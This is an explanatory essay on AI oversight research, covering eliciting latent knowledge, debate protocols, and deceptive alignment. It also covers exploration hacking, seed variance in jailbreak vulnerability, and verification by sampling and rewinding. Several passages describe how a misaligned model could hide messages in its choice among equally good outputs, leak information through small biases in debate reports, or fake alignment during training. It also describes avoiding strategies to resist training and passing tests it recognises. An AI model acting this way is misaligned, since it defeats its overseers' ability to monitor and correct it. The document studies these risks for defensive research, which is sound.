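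So the builder gives the humans AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, to teach them whatever physics they lack. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work, and conclude that the problem remains. Explaining to people how transistors fail may take the assistants much more computation than it took to train the predictor, which can learn this by gradient descent. If computation is limited, a reporter could still answer using everything the assisted humans know and nothing more. This counterexample depends on ARC's requirement that a solution need only a little more computation than training the unaligned system. A developer willing to use any amount of computation could avoid the counterexample.

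The builder can also try imitative generalization, a speculative proposal to search directly for the change to human beliefs that best predicts the videos. But the best predictive model might have no concept of a diamond, and people who adopted it wouldn't know how to answer the question.

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for demanding a strategy with no counterexamples, though they allow that the failures may never arise. First, a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon after systems pass that level, perhaps with little warning and no time to develop another. They therefore want one that works however large the models become and whatever they learn. Second, the standard speeds up research, because a researcher can test many strategies on paper, against very simple imaginary models, in the time it would take to run one experiment.

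### When every answer earns full marks

The human simulator and the direct translator differ in how many questions they get right, even if no one can check the hard ones. Other policies are equally right everywhere. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for giving output $y$ to input $x$, and consider all policies with

$$r(x, \pi(x)) = \max_y r(x, y) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

On yes/no questions with one correct answer, only one policy meets this condition. When the task is to write a program or plan an experiment, a great many policies do. Further training with the same reward cannot distinguish between them, even if it covers every possible input. Each of them has $e(\pi, x) = 0$ on every input, so its error rate is zero both on average and in the worst case over inputs.

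*Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from UK AISI's alignment team, describes what a misaligned system could do with this freedom. When asked which experiments to run, it could always give sound advice but consistently leave out the considerations its users had overlooked. It could also choose among equally good programs to leave a hidden message. If a program has 20 places where two choices are equally good, it has about a million versions, and picking one conveys 20 bits. A thousand such programs could carry 2,500 characters, about a page of text. In its research agenda, UK AISI says it expects the number of valid solutions to an open-ended task to grow exponentially with the length of the input.

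The post defines the problem in two ways. In one, the system maximises a secret second reward while scoring nearly as well as possible on the visible one. In the other, it uses its choice of output to pass information unrelated to the task. Preventing this should also make the secret reward hard to pursue. Both definitions matter even in low-stakes settings, because the harm comes from many answers that serve the same end.

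Rewarding a system for varied wording doesn't ensure that it chooses at random among good solutions, because it could vary the names of its variables and keep the same security hole in every program. *Unexploitable search* therefore proposes a game between a writer and a challenger. For each task, the challenger secretly picks a rule that marks some outputs as evil. The writer wins if its output is unmarked. Otherwise, the challenger wins by producing an unmarked output that scores about as well. With unlimited computation, the writer's best strategy is to choose evenly among all high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score, at least half of the writer's outputs are then good.

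A commenter objected that half is a poor result, and that the game could push a harmless writer into doing harm half the time, since the challenger can also mark harmless outputs as evil. The respondent answered that harmless outputs should vastly outnumber harmful ones, so choosing evenly among all outputs is nearly the same as always being harmless. The game is also meant mainly to stop the harmful choices from all serving one objective. The respondent conceded that the stronger aim of preventing harm altogether requires assumptions that probably don't hold. Another exchange concerned the research advice example. If reviewers would recognise an omission once somebody pointed it out, advice that included the missing point would earn more reward, and the two pieces of advice would no longer tie. How many policies tie therefore depends on what the overseer can recognise with help.

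### Correct verdicts that give something away

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the same freedom exists inside a debate protocol with a proven guarantee. Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who argues this wins by choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes away with another belief that the debater selected.

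The clearest example is a search problem in which a program must find any one of several marked entries in a long list. It checks random positions until it finds one, so its answer is always correct. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, but the program has not been asked which half. Its answer falls in that half three times out of four. If either half was equally likely beforehand to be the richer one, the honest program accidentally reveals about 0.19 bits of information about which it is. A program could deliberately reveal more by looking in one half more often than the other, and its answer would still always be correct.

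Holland and colleagues then analyse the protocol with cross-examination that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed for human judgments that are partly random. One debater works through a long computation and reports, at each step, the probability that the next bit is 1. The second debater can accept each report or stop the debate and call in the verifier, who samples that step and rules against the first debater if the report is too far off. Some tolerance is unavoidable because both debaters estimate probabilities from samples. The first debater can use this tolerance by adding a small amount $\Delta$ to every report if a hidden hypothesis is true and subtracting $\Delta$ if it is false.

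The tolerance depends on $d$, which is 150 times a constant $K$ that measures how strongly errors in single steps can affect the final answer. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$ and both debaters take enough samples, the first debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs 1. Over $T$ steps the transcript meanwhile reveals an amount of information about the hypothesis of at least the order of

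$$h \cdot \min\{1, \Delta^2 T\},$$

where $h$ is the verifier's initial uncertainty in bits. The result assumes that every step's probability lies between 1% and 99%. For $K = 1$ the bias has to stay below 1/2,400, so $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, and for $K = 10$ it takes a hundred times as many. These numbers indicate scale only, since the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. They suggest a slow leak that matters in very long debates, or across many debates on which the same bias acts.

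None of this contradicts the original theorem, which is about the verdict, and Holland and colleagues present their result as a complement to it. They also propose a partial remedy, in which the second debater may challenge a persistent bias over the last $W$ steps as well as a large error in a single step. A debater whose reports are always biased in the same direction by $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unbiased debater wins with probability at least 3/5. A window of a little over 256 steps is enough to catch the largest biases that previously went unpunished, but the verifier has to do more work. Because the check compares averages, a debater who raised the odd-numbered reports and lowered the even-numbered ones would still pass it, and a reader who knew the pattern could recover the hypothesis.

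### How to shrink the set

The worst case here is the worst policy in the set that fits the training data, so improving it requires removing the worst policies from that set. A developer can do this with a training signal that distinguishes between more policies, or by restricting training to a class of policies that contains no bad ones.

A few training examples in which two motives conflict can greatly change which one a model follows. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model to choose ships for trade routes. Before the fine-tuning, one version read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. In all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, the two motives led to the same choice. On new cases where they conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and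 the second chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. After that, the first version followed the charter 13% of the time and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an overseer who only asked about its motives wouldn't have noticed the change.

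Those 164 examples worked because somebody knew the right answer to each, but in the vault no one can label the cases that would separate the two reporters. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to get round this by telling the model how reliable each piece of feedback is. In one small experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct and often earned reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Each training prompt carried a label, from 50% to 150%, for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and in testing the researchers set the label to 0%. On average, the model's rate of endorsing wrong answers fell from 48% to 22%, though three of the nine runs showed no real improvement. Because no training label was below 50%, a policy that still agreed with wrong answers at 0% would have fitted the data just as well.

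For a restricted class, there is a classical guarantee that really does cover the worst policy. Take a class of $M$ policies and $n$ correctly labeled inputs drawn at random from $D$. A policy with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ matches all the labels with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the chance that any such policy in the class matches them is at most $M(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To make this smaller than $\delta$, it is enough to have

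$$n \ge \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, about 70,000 labels are enough for rules that can be written in 1,000 bits. If the rules are instead all possible settings of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the formula gives about a trillion labels. The guarantee also holds only for questions drawn from the same distribution as the labeled ones, and the labeled set excludes the vault's hard cases by construction.

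Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a restriction that excludes the human simulator for some reason other than its answers. They first consider penalising complexity, since a direct translator needs only a mapping between two sets of concepts, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, and the mapping grows with the predictor and may eventually become larger. They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computation. They still can't rule out that simulating a human takes so little computation that the penalty would favour the simulator.

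Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the final video instead of on earlier stages of the prediction. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later. The tampering determines what the human will believe, so a bad reporter can rely on that earlier stage and avoid the penalty. In 2021 Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that the problem can be solved in the worst case.

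Some experimental evidence supports restricting the class. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. Linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of a network's internal signals, usually recovered the correct answer anyway. A probe is too simple to simulate a human. But these models had learned one planted error, and it is harder to know whether a much stronger model would store what it knows in such an accessible form.

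Reading documents about the charter before fine-tuning, as in the ship experiment, does neither of these things, because it makes some policies more likely than others but leaves all of them in the set. The effect may not last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the influence of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

For policies that tie on reward everywhere, a richer signal means scoring something besides the quality of the answer, as the check on persistent bias does. The restricted version keeps the system close to what people would do. One commenter on *Unexploitable search* preferred this to the randomisation game. A person continues the system's work from some intermediate point, a second model learns to imitate such continuations, and the system is penalised for departing from them. Choices that look strange to people are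 therefore penalised, whatever purpose they serve. The reply was that this method ties the system to human ability and needs a steady supply of skilled people, and that neither would be acceptable for the automated AI research the proposal is meant to make safe.

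## How much depends on which policy a training run happens to produce?

Better data or a restricted policy class shrinks the set of policies that fit the data, but rarely to a single policy. The training run determines which of the remaining policies a developer gets, and training may almost never produce the worst one. Shlegeris wrote his 2021 post on worst-case thinking after he noticed he was confusing an argument about an AI that works against its overseers with one about a training process that merely might turn out badly.

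### A search for gaps and a draw from many policies

If ten smart people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will look for a harmful action that all ten will miss, so it makes little difference how rare such actions are. Shlegeris thinks worst-case assumptions are right in this situation. A developer who blocks only some of the strategies that would get a misaligned AI through training has made little progress, because the AI will use one that remains.

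Gradient descent doesn't search for policies that would hurt anyone. Shlegeris argues that if a few misaligned policies could get through training, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". A policy that no run produces can't do anything. He writes that if half the policies gradient descent might find were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving.

Say a misaligned AI has ten ways past its overseers and the developer closes nine. If the AI searches well, it finds the tenth, and the risk is the same as before. Now say training can end in any of ten bad policies, each with probability 1%, and the developer finds a way to rule out nine of them. The risk falls from 10% to 1%. In symbols, let $q(\pi)$ be the probability that training produces policy $\pi$ and let $B$ be the set of bad policies. The risk from one run is

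$$\Pr(\text{bad policy}) = \sum_{\pi \in B} q(\pi).$$

Removing policies from $B$ lowers this sum. The worst case over policies can stay just as bad until the last of them is gone.

Both arguments can apply to the same project. If training has a 0.1% chance of producing a misaligned model, the total risk is 0.1% times the chance that this model finds a gap. Closing nine gaps out of ten does little to reduce the chance that the model finds one.

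### Other reasons for assuming the worst

Shlegeris gives several more reasons why people assume the worst, and argues that each calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone dealing with an AI that searches for actions can agree that the action is strange and reply that a powerful process is selecting for strange actions. Someone who thinks most available policies are bad should deny that the scenario is far-fetched and argue about the distribution of policies.

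Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. If someone objects that the scenario is pessimistic, the right reply is to agree and keep the assumption until somebody shows that it makes the problem impossible. *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses worst cases this way in its builder and breaker game.

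A researcher may also concentrate on the situations where extra work helps most. If the chance of catastrophe, $P$, follows a logistic curve in the amount of alignment progress, a little progress changes $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$. That product is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $P$ is 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces the chance of catastrophe about 25 times as much at 50%. People who put $P$ well below 50% should therefore plan for worse situations than they expect, and people who put it well above 50% should plan for better ones, without claiming that those situations are likely.

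When many failures are possible, the chance of at least one can be much higher than the chance of any particular one. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join the labelers and poison the training data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.1% chance and they were independent, there would be a 9.5% chance of at least one happening. A commenter reported a similar problem at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. At exactly 95%, with independent failures, at least one service would be down 46% of the time. So any one scenario probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing. Ryan Greenblatt added that people are generally too optimistic about their plans.

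Mary Phuong suggested sorting all of these under two headings: reasons to believe that things will go badly, and reasons to work on the cases where they do. One reviewer of the post found it "relatively banal", saying that it lacked a clear thread and listed things to say when challenged without identifying deep differences between the arguments. That is fair about the later items, which are mostly advice on where to direct effort. But the difference between a search and a draw is a deep one, because it determines whether a partial improvement reduces the risk. Another reviewer wrote that the post had cleared up a confusion he hadn't known he had.

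### Counting policies

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) claim in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". They call a model deceptively aligned if it has a goal of its own and performs well in training only to avoid being changed.

Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, training leaves it alone and it reaches B three times. The robot must meet their three conditions for deceptive alignment. It must have a goal that extends beyond the current run, know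 what training rewards, and expect the modifications to stop.

The counting argument is about which goal such a model would have. A model that meets the conditions has an incentive to learn what training rewards, and once it has, it behaves well whatever its goal is. Training then does little to change that goal, which stays roughly as it was at that moment. Most goals that agree with the intended one on the training data disagree with it elsewhere, so the preserved goal is probably misaligned.

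Hubinger and colleagues also list considerations that don't depend on the count. A deceptive model has to use computation to look for chances to defect, which training might penalise. But it may also be simpler to describe, since it can infer the training objective from its surroundings instead of storing it. They call the analysis speculative.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the inference that training is more likely to produce a kind of model because there are more possible models of that kind. Their main target is a version of this argument by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, about models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. They construct a parallel argument about memorisation. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, while networks that only memorise their training data can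 do anything on other inputs. Memorising networks are therefore more numerous, and by the same reasoning training should produce them.

Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training problems perfectly. The share of those functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained this way do learn to add. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment that rules out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad functions. Researchers rewarded failure on held-out data and found networks that fit the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on the held-out data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training found a nearby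 network that scored 98.5%.

This is strong evidence against giving the same probability to every policy that fits the training data. The parallel with memorisation is weaker evidence about deception, because developers can measure memorisation on held-out data and change their methods until it goes away, whereas a deceptive model does well on held-out data too.

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to explain what is wrong with the equal weights. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disc. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn,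 and a count of goals likewise depends on how one lists them.

A commenter objected that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable list of goals, unless someone built much specific information into it. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing share would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author conceded that counts give some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. The commenter had already said that almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the odds.

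### Runs that differ only by chance

Repeating the same training is a more direct way to learn about $q$. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting values of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test questions they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

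The copies were also tested on questions that a model gets wrong if it only checks whether the words match. Such a model will conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On these reversals, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. Results on most other kinds of trick question were consistent across the copies, so chance differences between runs mattered mainly where the training data didn't settle which rule to learn. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that had learned some grammar and those that relied on word matching sit in separate basins of the training loss.

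*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* distinguishes this kind of failure from a more familiar one. In the familiar kind, a program that diagnoses skin cancer may learn to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks do predict cancer in the training data, so every copy trained on that data should pick up the same flaw. When copies show different flaws, as the seeds described earlier did, the data didn't determine which rule they learned.

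Newer results on language models also show that the run matters. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports significant variation between fine-tuning seeds, in overall scores and in answers to individual questions. In the most thorough test, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model drop its safeguards. They started from 75 models with a billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 collections of text. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and ran the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

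They then compared which prompts broke which models. The correlation between two models was 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 if they came from runs on the same text with different seeds, and 0.779 if the runs used different text. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of cases when they came from one pretraining run, and in 27% when they came from two runs on the same text. A developer can't reproduce a policy by recording the seed, because parallel computation on graphics chips isn't perfectly repeatable, and repeating a run from its own seed on other hardware gave a correlation of only 0.844.

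How often a model broke, rather than which prompts broke it, depended more on the text, which explained 49% of the variance, while the pretraining run explained 32% and the order of the safety training 19%. The automatic judge that Chang and colleagues used missed many refusals. It scored 53% of responses as compliant on average, and a human audit lowered the figure to 28%. The gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs remained when people labeled the responses of four models.

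Some behaviour seems to vary less. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples to behave badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the learning schedule made no meaningful difference to misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice. Misalignment mostly rose as the training error fell. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but after the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses, they could push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. Developers choose such details without thinking about safety, so to them this variation can be as accidental as variation from the random seed.

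These experiments measure differences common enough to appear in a handful of runs, so they provide little evidence about an outcome that occurs in one run in a thousand. A comparison of three seeds would miss such an outcome 99.7% of the time, and 100 runs would still miss it 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which a single pretraining run at 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so 3,000 such runs would take 45 million. Even for fine-tuning, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that cost makes comparisons across several seeds rare. Anyone who gives a figure like 0.1% for a frontier model is relying on an argument about training rather than a count of runs.

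### Keeping the best of fifty

Suppose the figure is known anyway, and one run in 1,000 yields a bad policy. A developer who trains once and deploys the result runs a risk of 0.1%. A developer who trains 50 times and deploys one of the results at random also runs a risk of 0.1%. Developers don't usually choose at random, though. They keep the run with the best score. If a bad policy always scores highest, one bad run among the 50 is enough, and the risk is

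$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

With 1,000 runs it would be 63%. Gradient descent itself is no more biased than before, but the developer's choice among its results acts as a search for whatever scores well.

How much the selection adds depends on where bad policies fall in the ranking. The table assumes 50 independent runs, each with a 0.1% chance of producing a bad policy.

| Score of a bad policy | Risk after keeping the best of 50 |
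|---|---|
| Always below every good policy | Practically zero |
| Spread like the scores of good policies | 0.1% |
| Somewhere in the top half | 0.2% |
| Somewhere in the top tenth | About 1% |
| Always above every good policy | 4.9% |

The last row is plausible when the score comes from a fallible overseer. The reporter described earlier that simulates its human labelers copies their mistakes and so scores higher than an honest one. A policy that has learned what impresses a judge would have a similar advantage.

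However, the differences between good runs are often mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. For the smaller size, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average by only 0.09% on the test set, so choosing a run by its validation score was little better than choosing at random. The larger size varied much more from run to run, and a good validation score did predict a good test score. Selection gives a developer better models only if scores reflect real differences between them, but when they do, selection can also favour a bad policy that scores well.

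The runs may not be independent either. In the jailbreak experiment, models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. If a rare bad disposition also came from pretraining, 50 fine-tunings of the same base model would nearly all have it or nearly all lack it, and keeping the best would leave the risk close to 0.1%. Nobody has measured whether misaligned goals depend on the pretraining run as jailbreak vulnerabilities do.

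Selection can also reduce the risk if the developer tests for the bad behaviour itself and retrains whenever a model fails. Let $p$ be the share of runs that are bad and $m$ the chance that a bad policy passes the test, and assume that good policies always pass. The odds that a policy which passed is bad are

$$m \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and a test misses one bad policy in ten, testing reduces the risk to 0.01%. If half of all runs are bad, the same test leaves a risk of 9%. The test is nearly sufficient in the first case and plainly insufficient in the second, which again illustrates Shlegeris's point about frequency. But the miss rate $m$, unlike $p$, depends on how a finished policy responds to the test, and a policy that recognises the test can pass it every time. In that case, retraining until a policy passes achieves nothing.

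### When the model affects its own training

Everything so far treats $q$ as a fact about the training algorithm, which the policies can't change. That is reasonable for policies that never exist, but less so for a policy that the run passes through before its final result, because later training steps depend on what the model does.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more or less likely to repeat what it tried, depending on the reward, so it can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. Ordinary models miss good strategies by accident. If a model tries a strategy in one episode out of a billion and training lasts ten million episodes, there is only about a 1% chance that training ever rewards it. A model that understood its situation could avoid strategies on purpose to keep training from changing it in ways it didn't want. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In a footnote,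 Hubinger and colleagues raised the related possibility that a deceptive model could arrange its own workings so that updates don't change its goal.

Suppose 10% of training runs pass through a misaligned policy at some point, and further training corrects 99% of those. Then 0.1% of runs would end up misaligned. If such a policy could influence its training enough to halve the rate of correction, to about 50%, about 5% of runs would end up misaligned. Part of the training process would then favour bad policies, even though gradient descent itself still would not.

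UK AISI treats exploration hacking as an obstacle to its plans for debate, which need training to reach an equilibrium. A model that held back during training could also produce stable results, so stability doesn't show that training has reached an equilibrium. The institute hopes that newer learning theory will describe neural networks better than the proofs that require convexity.

Its proposals for detecting the problem compare the model with something outside it. One lets a trusted model attempt the same task many times and uses the best attempt to estimate the reward that exploration should have found. Another, for debate, freezes one debater and trains its opponent further against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that the two hadn't been holding back. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the trusted model may be too weak to find the strategy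 that the stronger one avoided, and the opponent in the second test is itself a model that might be choosing what to try.

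## What happens when the judge or labeler is wrong?

Training rewards a model for whatever the overseer approves, so even a perfect training run teaches the model the overseer's mistakes. The damage depends on how many mistakes the overseer makes and, often more, on which cases it gets wrong.

Researchers model a fallible judge in several ways, the mildest of which is independent noise, where the judge errs by chance and may get the same question right the next time. In another model, the judge has blind spots scattered at random, which are questions he answers wrongly every time. Blind spots are worse if an adversary chooses them or if they happen to coincide with the questions that matter. In the most severe model, someone can persuade the judge to give a wrong answer to a question he would otherwise have answered correctly.

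The table compares these for a judge who is wrong 1% of the time. One task is a 100-step argument that fails if the judge gets any step wrong. The other is a majority vote over 101 questions whose true answers are all yes.

| Judge's errors | Chance of a wrong result, 100-step argument | Chance of a wrong result, 101-question vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 63%, or about 3% if he answers each question three times and the majority counts | Practically zero |
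| Blind spots in random places | 63%, however often he answers | Practically zero |
| One blind spot, placed by an adversary | 100% | Zero, since 51 wrong answers are needed |
| Errors he can be talked into | 100% if someone wants it | 100% if someone wants it |

### Noise

Taking the majority vote of several raters reduces errors that are independent. If each rater is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 11 raters is wrong only 3.4% of the time. But small changes in the probability of approval can add up over a long computation. An argument of 100 steps always passes if raters are certain to approve each step, but passes only 37% of the time if they approve each step independently with probability 99%.

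For this reason, the debate theorem for random judgments by Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers only computations that are *K-Lipschitz*. Let $M$ be the full procedure that careful people would follow if they had the time, and let the oracle $O$ stand for their answers to single questions. Then $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$,

$$\sup_x \left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \sup_z \left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

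Here $x$ ranges over inputs to the whole procedure and $z$ over single questions to the judge. If the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than $K$ points.

The value of $K$ depends on how the procedure uses the answers. For the 100-step argument, it can be as high as 100. For a long majority vote in which raters say yes to each question 90% of the time, it is only about 2.5, because every probability would have to fall by 40 points before the majority flipped. If raters are evenly split on every question, $K$ is about $0.8\sqrt{T}$ for a vote over $T$ questions. The number of judgments in the theorem grows with $K^2$, so debate saves work only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. In an evenly split vote, $K$ grows at the same rate as $\sqrt{T}$, so debate doesn't save work.

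In the protocol, one debater reports the probability of each next bit, and the other can have the verifier check a report by sampling. Each debater also asks an independent copy of its opponent for a random number. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and use it to draw the next bit, so neither debater can bias the draw alone.

The number of answers the verifier needs doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but it is very large. For $K = 1$, the protocol as written takes about 20 million answers to a single question and allows an error of 1/600 in the reported probability. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a version checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different ones. An honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, so the majority of 101 independent debates would be wrong at most about 2% of the time.

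Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater excludes a study and claims that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If the other debater objects, raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if about three quarters of them agree. This works well when raters disagree or make occasional mistakes. But if the study has a real flaw that only a quarter of raters can see, a debater who claims that three quarters would see it loses and one who claims a quarter wins, because the theorem defines the right answer by what raters say.

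The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of a judge who is slightly off on every question, but not of one who is badly wrong on a few. With $K = 2.5$, a judge whose probabilities are all within two points of the ideal changes the result by at most five points. If the judge is completely wrong on even one question in a million, the largest difference on the right-hand side is 1. The bound is then 2.5, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1.

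Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this question open. They point out that in practice the judge is often a reward model trained on a limited sample of human judgments, so it probably has flaws. They ask whether debate can still verify a computation when the oracle errs on an arbitrary subset of questions of limited size, or makes arbitrary errors on a randomly chosen subset.

### Finding a false answer by sampling

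If a computation's output doesn't depend on any small set of answers, an adversary can't change it by falsifying a few of them. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use this idea to check a single AI system without an honest opponent. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change, whichever answers those are.

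The definition covers computations in which one answer determines the next question. Suppose a reviewer asks whether a study had a control group, then follows one of two lists of questions depending on the answer. A false answer leads to the wrong list, but the definition counts this as only one false answer because the later answers are correct for the questions actually asked. So a branching computation is robust only if its output stays the same when a false answer sends it down the wrong branch.

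Suppose the AI system, called the prover, claims a false result for a 5%-robust computation. It has to supply a list of all the judge's answers that leads to this result. By the definition of robustness, more than 5% of the answers on any such list must be false. The verifier picks $t$ answers at random and puts the same questions to the judge, and the chance of missing every false answer is less than

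$$(1-\varepsilon)^t = 0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\% \quad \text{for } t = 60.$$

The number is 60 whether the list has a thousand answers or a billion. In their simplest protocol, Chen and colleagues take $2/\varepsilon$ samples, or 40 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, which miss with probability at most $1/e^2$, about 13.5%. Repeating the check lowers that probability.

The prover must not be able to change the list after it learns which answers the verifier wants to see. Otherwise it could give true answers to the 60 sampled questions and hide the false ones elsewhere. Chen and colleagues solve this cryptographically by having the prover first send a short fingerprint that fixes the whole list. This protects only against provers without enough computing power to forge fingerprints. They also describe a version without that limitation, but it requires more work from the verifier. In both versions, the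 prover must also show that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.

In a debate, an honest opponent can point to the one false step in an argument of a million steps, and the judge checks only that step. A random sample of 60 steps would include it 0.006% of the time. A protocol with a single prover has no opponent to find the error, so it relies on the argument being robust, meaning that a few wrong answers don't change the output. No single-prover protocol can avoid this requirement for every computation, because if the output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

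Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume robustness when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers isn't worth much. They suggest that asking several people, or rephrasing the question, could make many tasks robust. If three rephrasings each have a 1% chance of an error, and the errors are independent, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of an error somewhere in 100 steps falls from 63% to about 3%. Rephrasing doesn't help with a mistake that everyone makes.

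They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. UK AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one fragile point. For instance, a debater may restate the question before presenting evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, all the evidence addresses the wrong question. The institute's alignment team hopes for theorems that turn fragile computations into stable ones, like those that exist in some theoretical settings. The team also hopes to show that accidental mistakes at a fragile point do less harm than deliberate ones, so that a weaker condition would suffice. A later debate protocol relies on a similar condition called ρ-stability.

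### Rewinding the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a simpler method, rewinding the AI model. The verifier usually controls the machine that runs the model, so it can save and restore the model's state. Once the model has fixed its list of answers, the verifier saves that state and asks for one entry, then restores the state and asks for another. The restored model has no memory of the earlier request, so it can't fit its answers to the pattern of questions.

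For robust computations, an honest model always convinces the verifier, and a cheating one succeeds with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. Repetition can make that probability arbitrarily small. The verifier needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ judgments, and after it reads the computation once in preparation, the verifier's running time hardly depends on the computation's size. But the guarantee fails if a cheating model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as a file on another server.

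Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier as the judge. As in an experiment from the original 2018 debate proposal, the classifier receives only six nonzero pixels of a handwritten digit. It identifies the digit correctly for 59.4% of these partial views. The computation takes many random views of one image and accepts a digit if the classifier picks it for more than half of them. The researchers ran it on 50 images, with between 256 and about 67 million views each.

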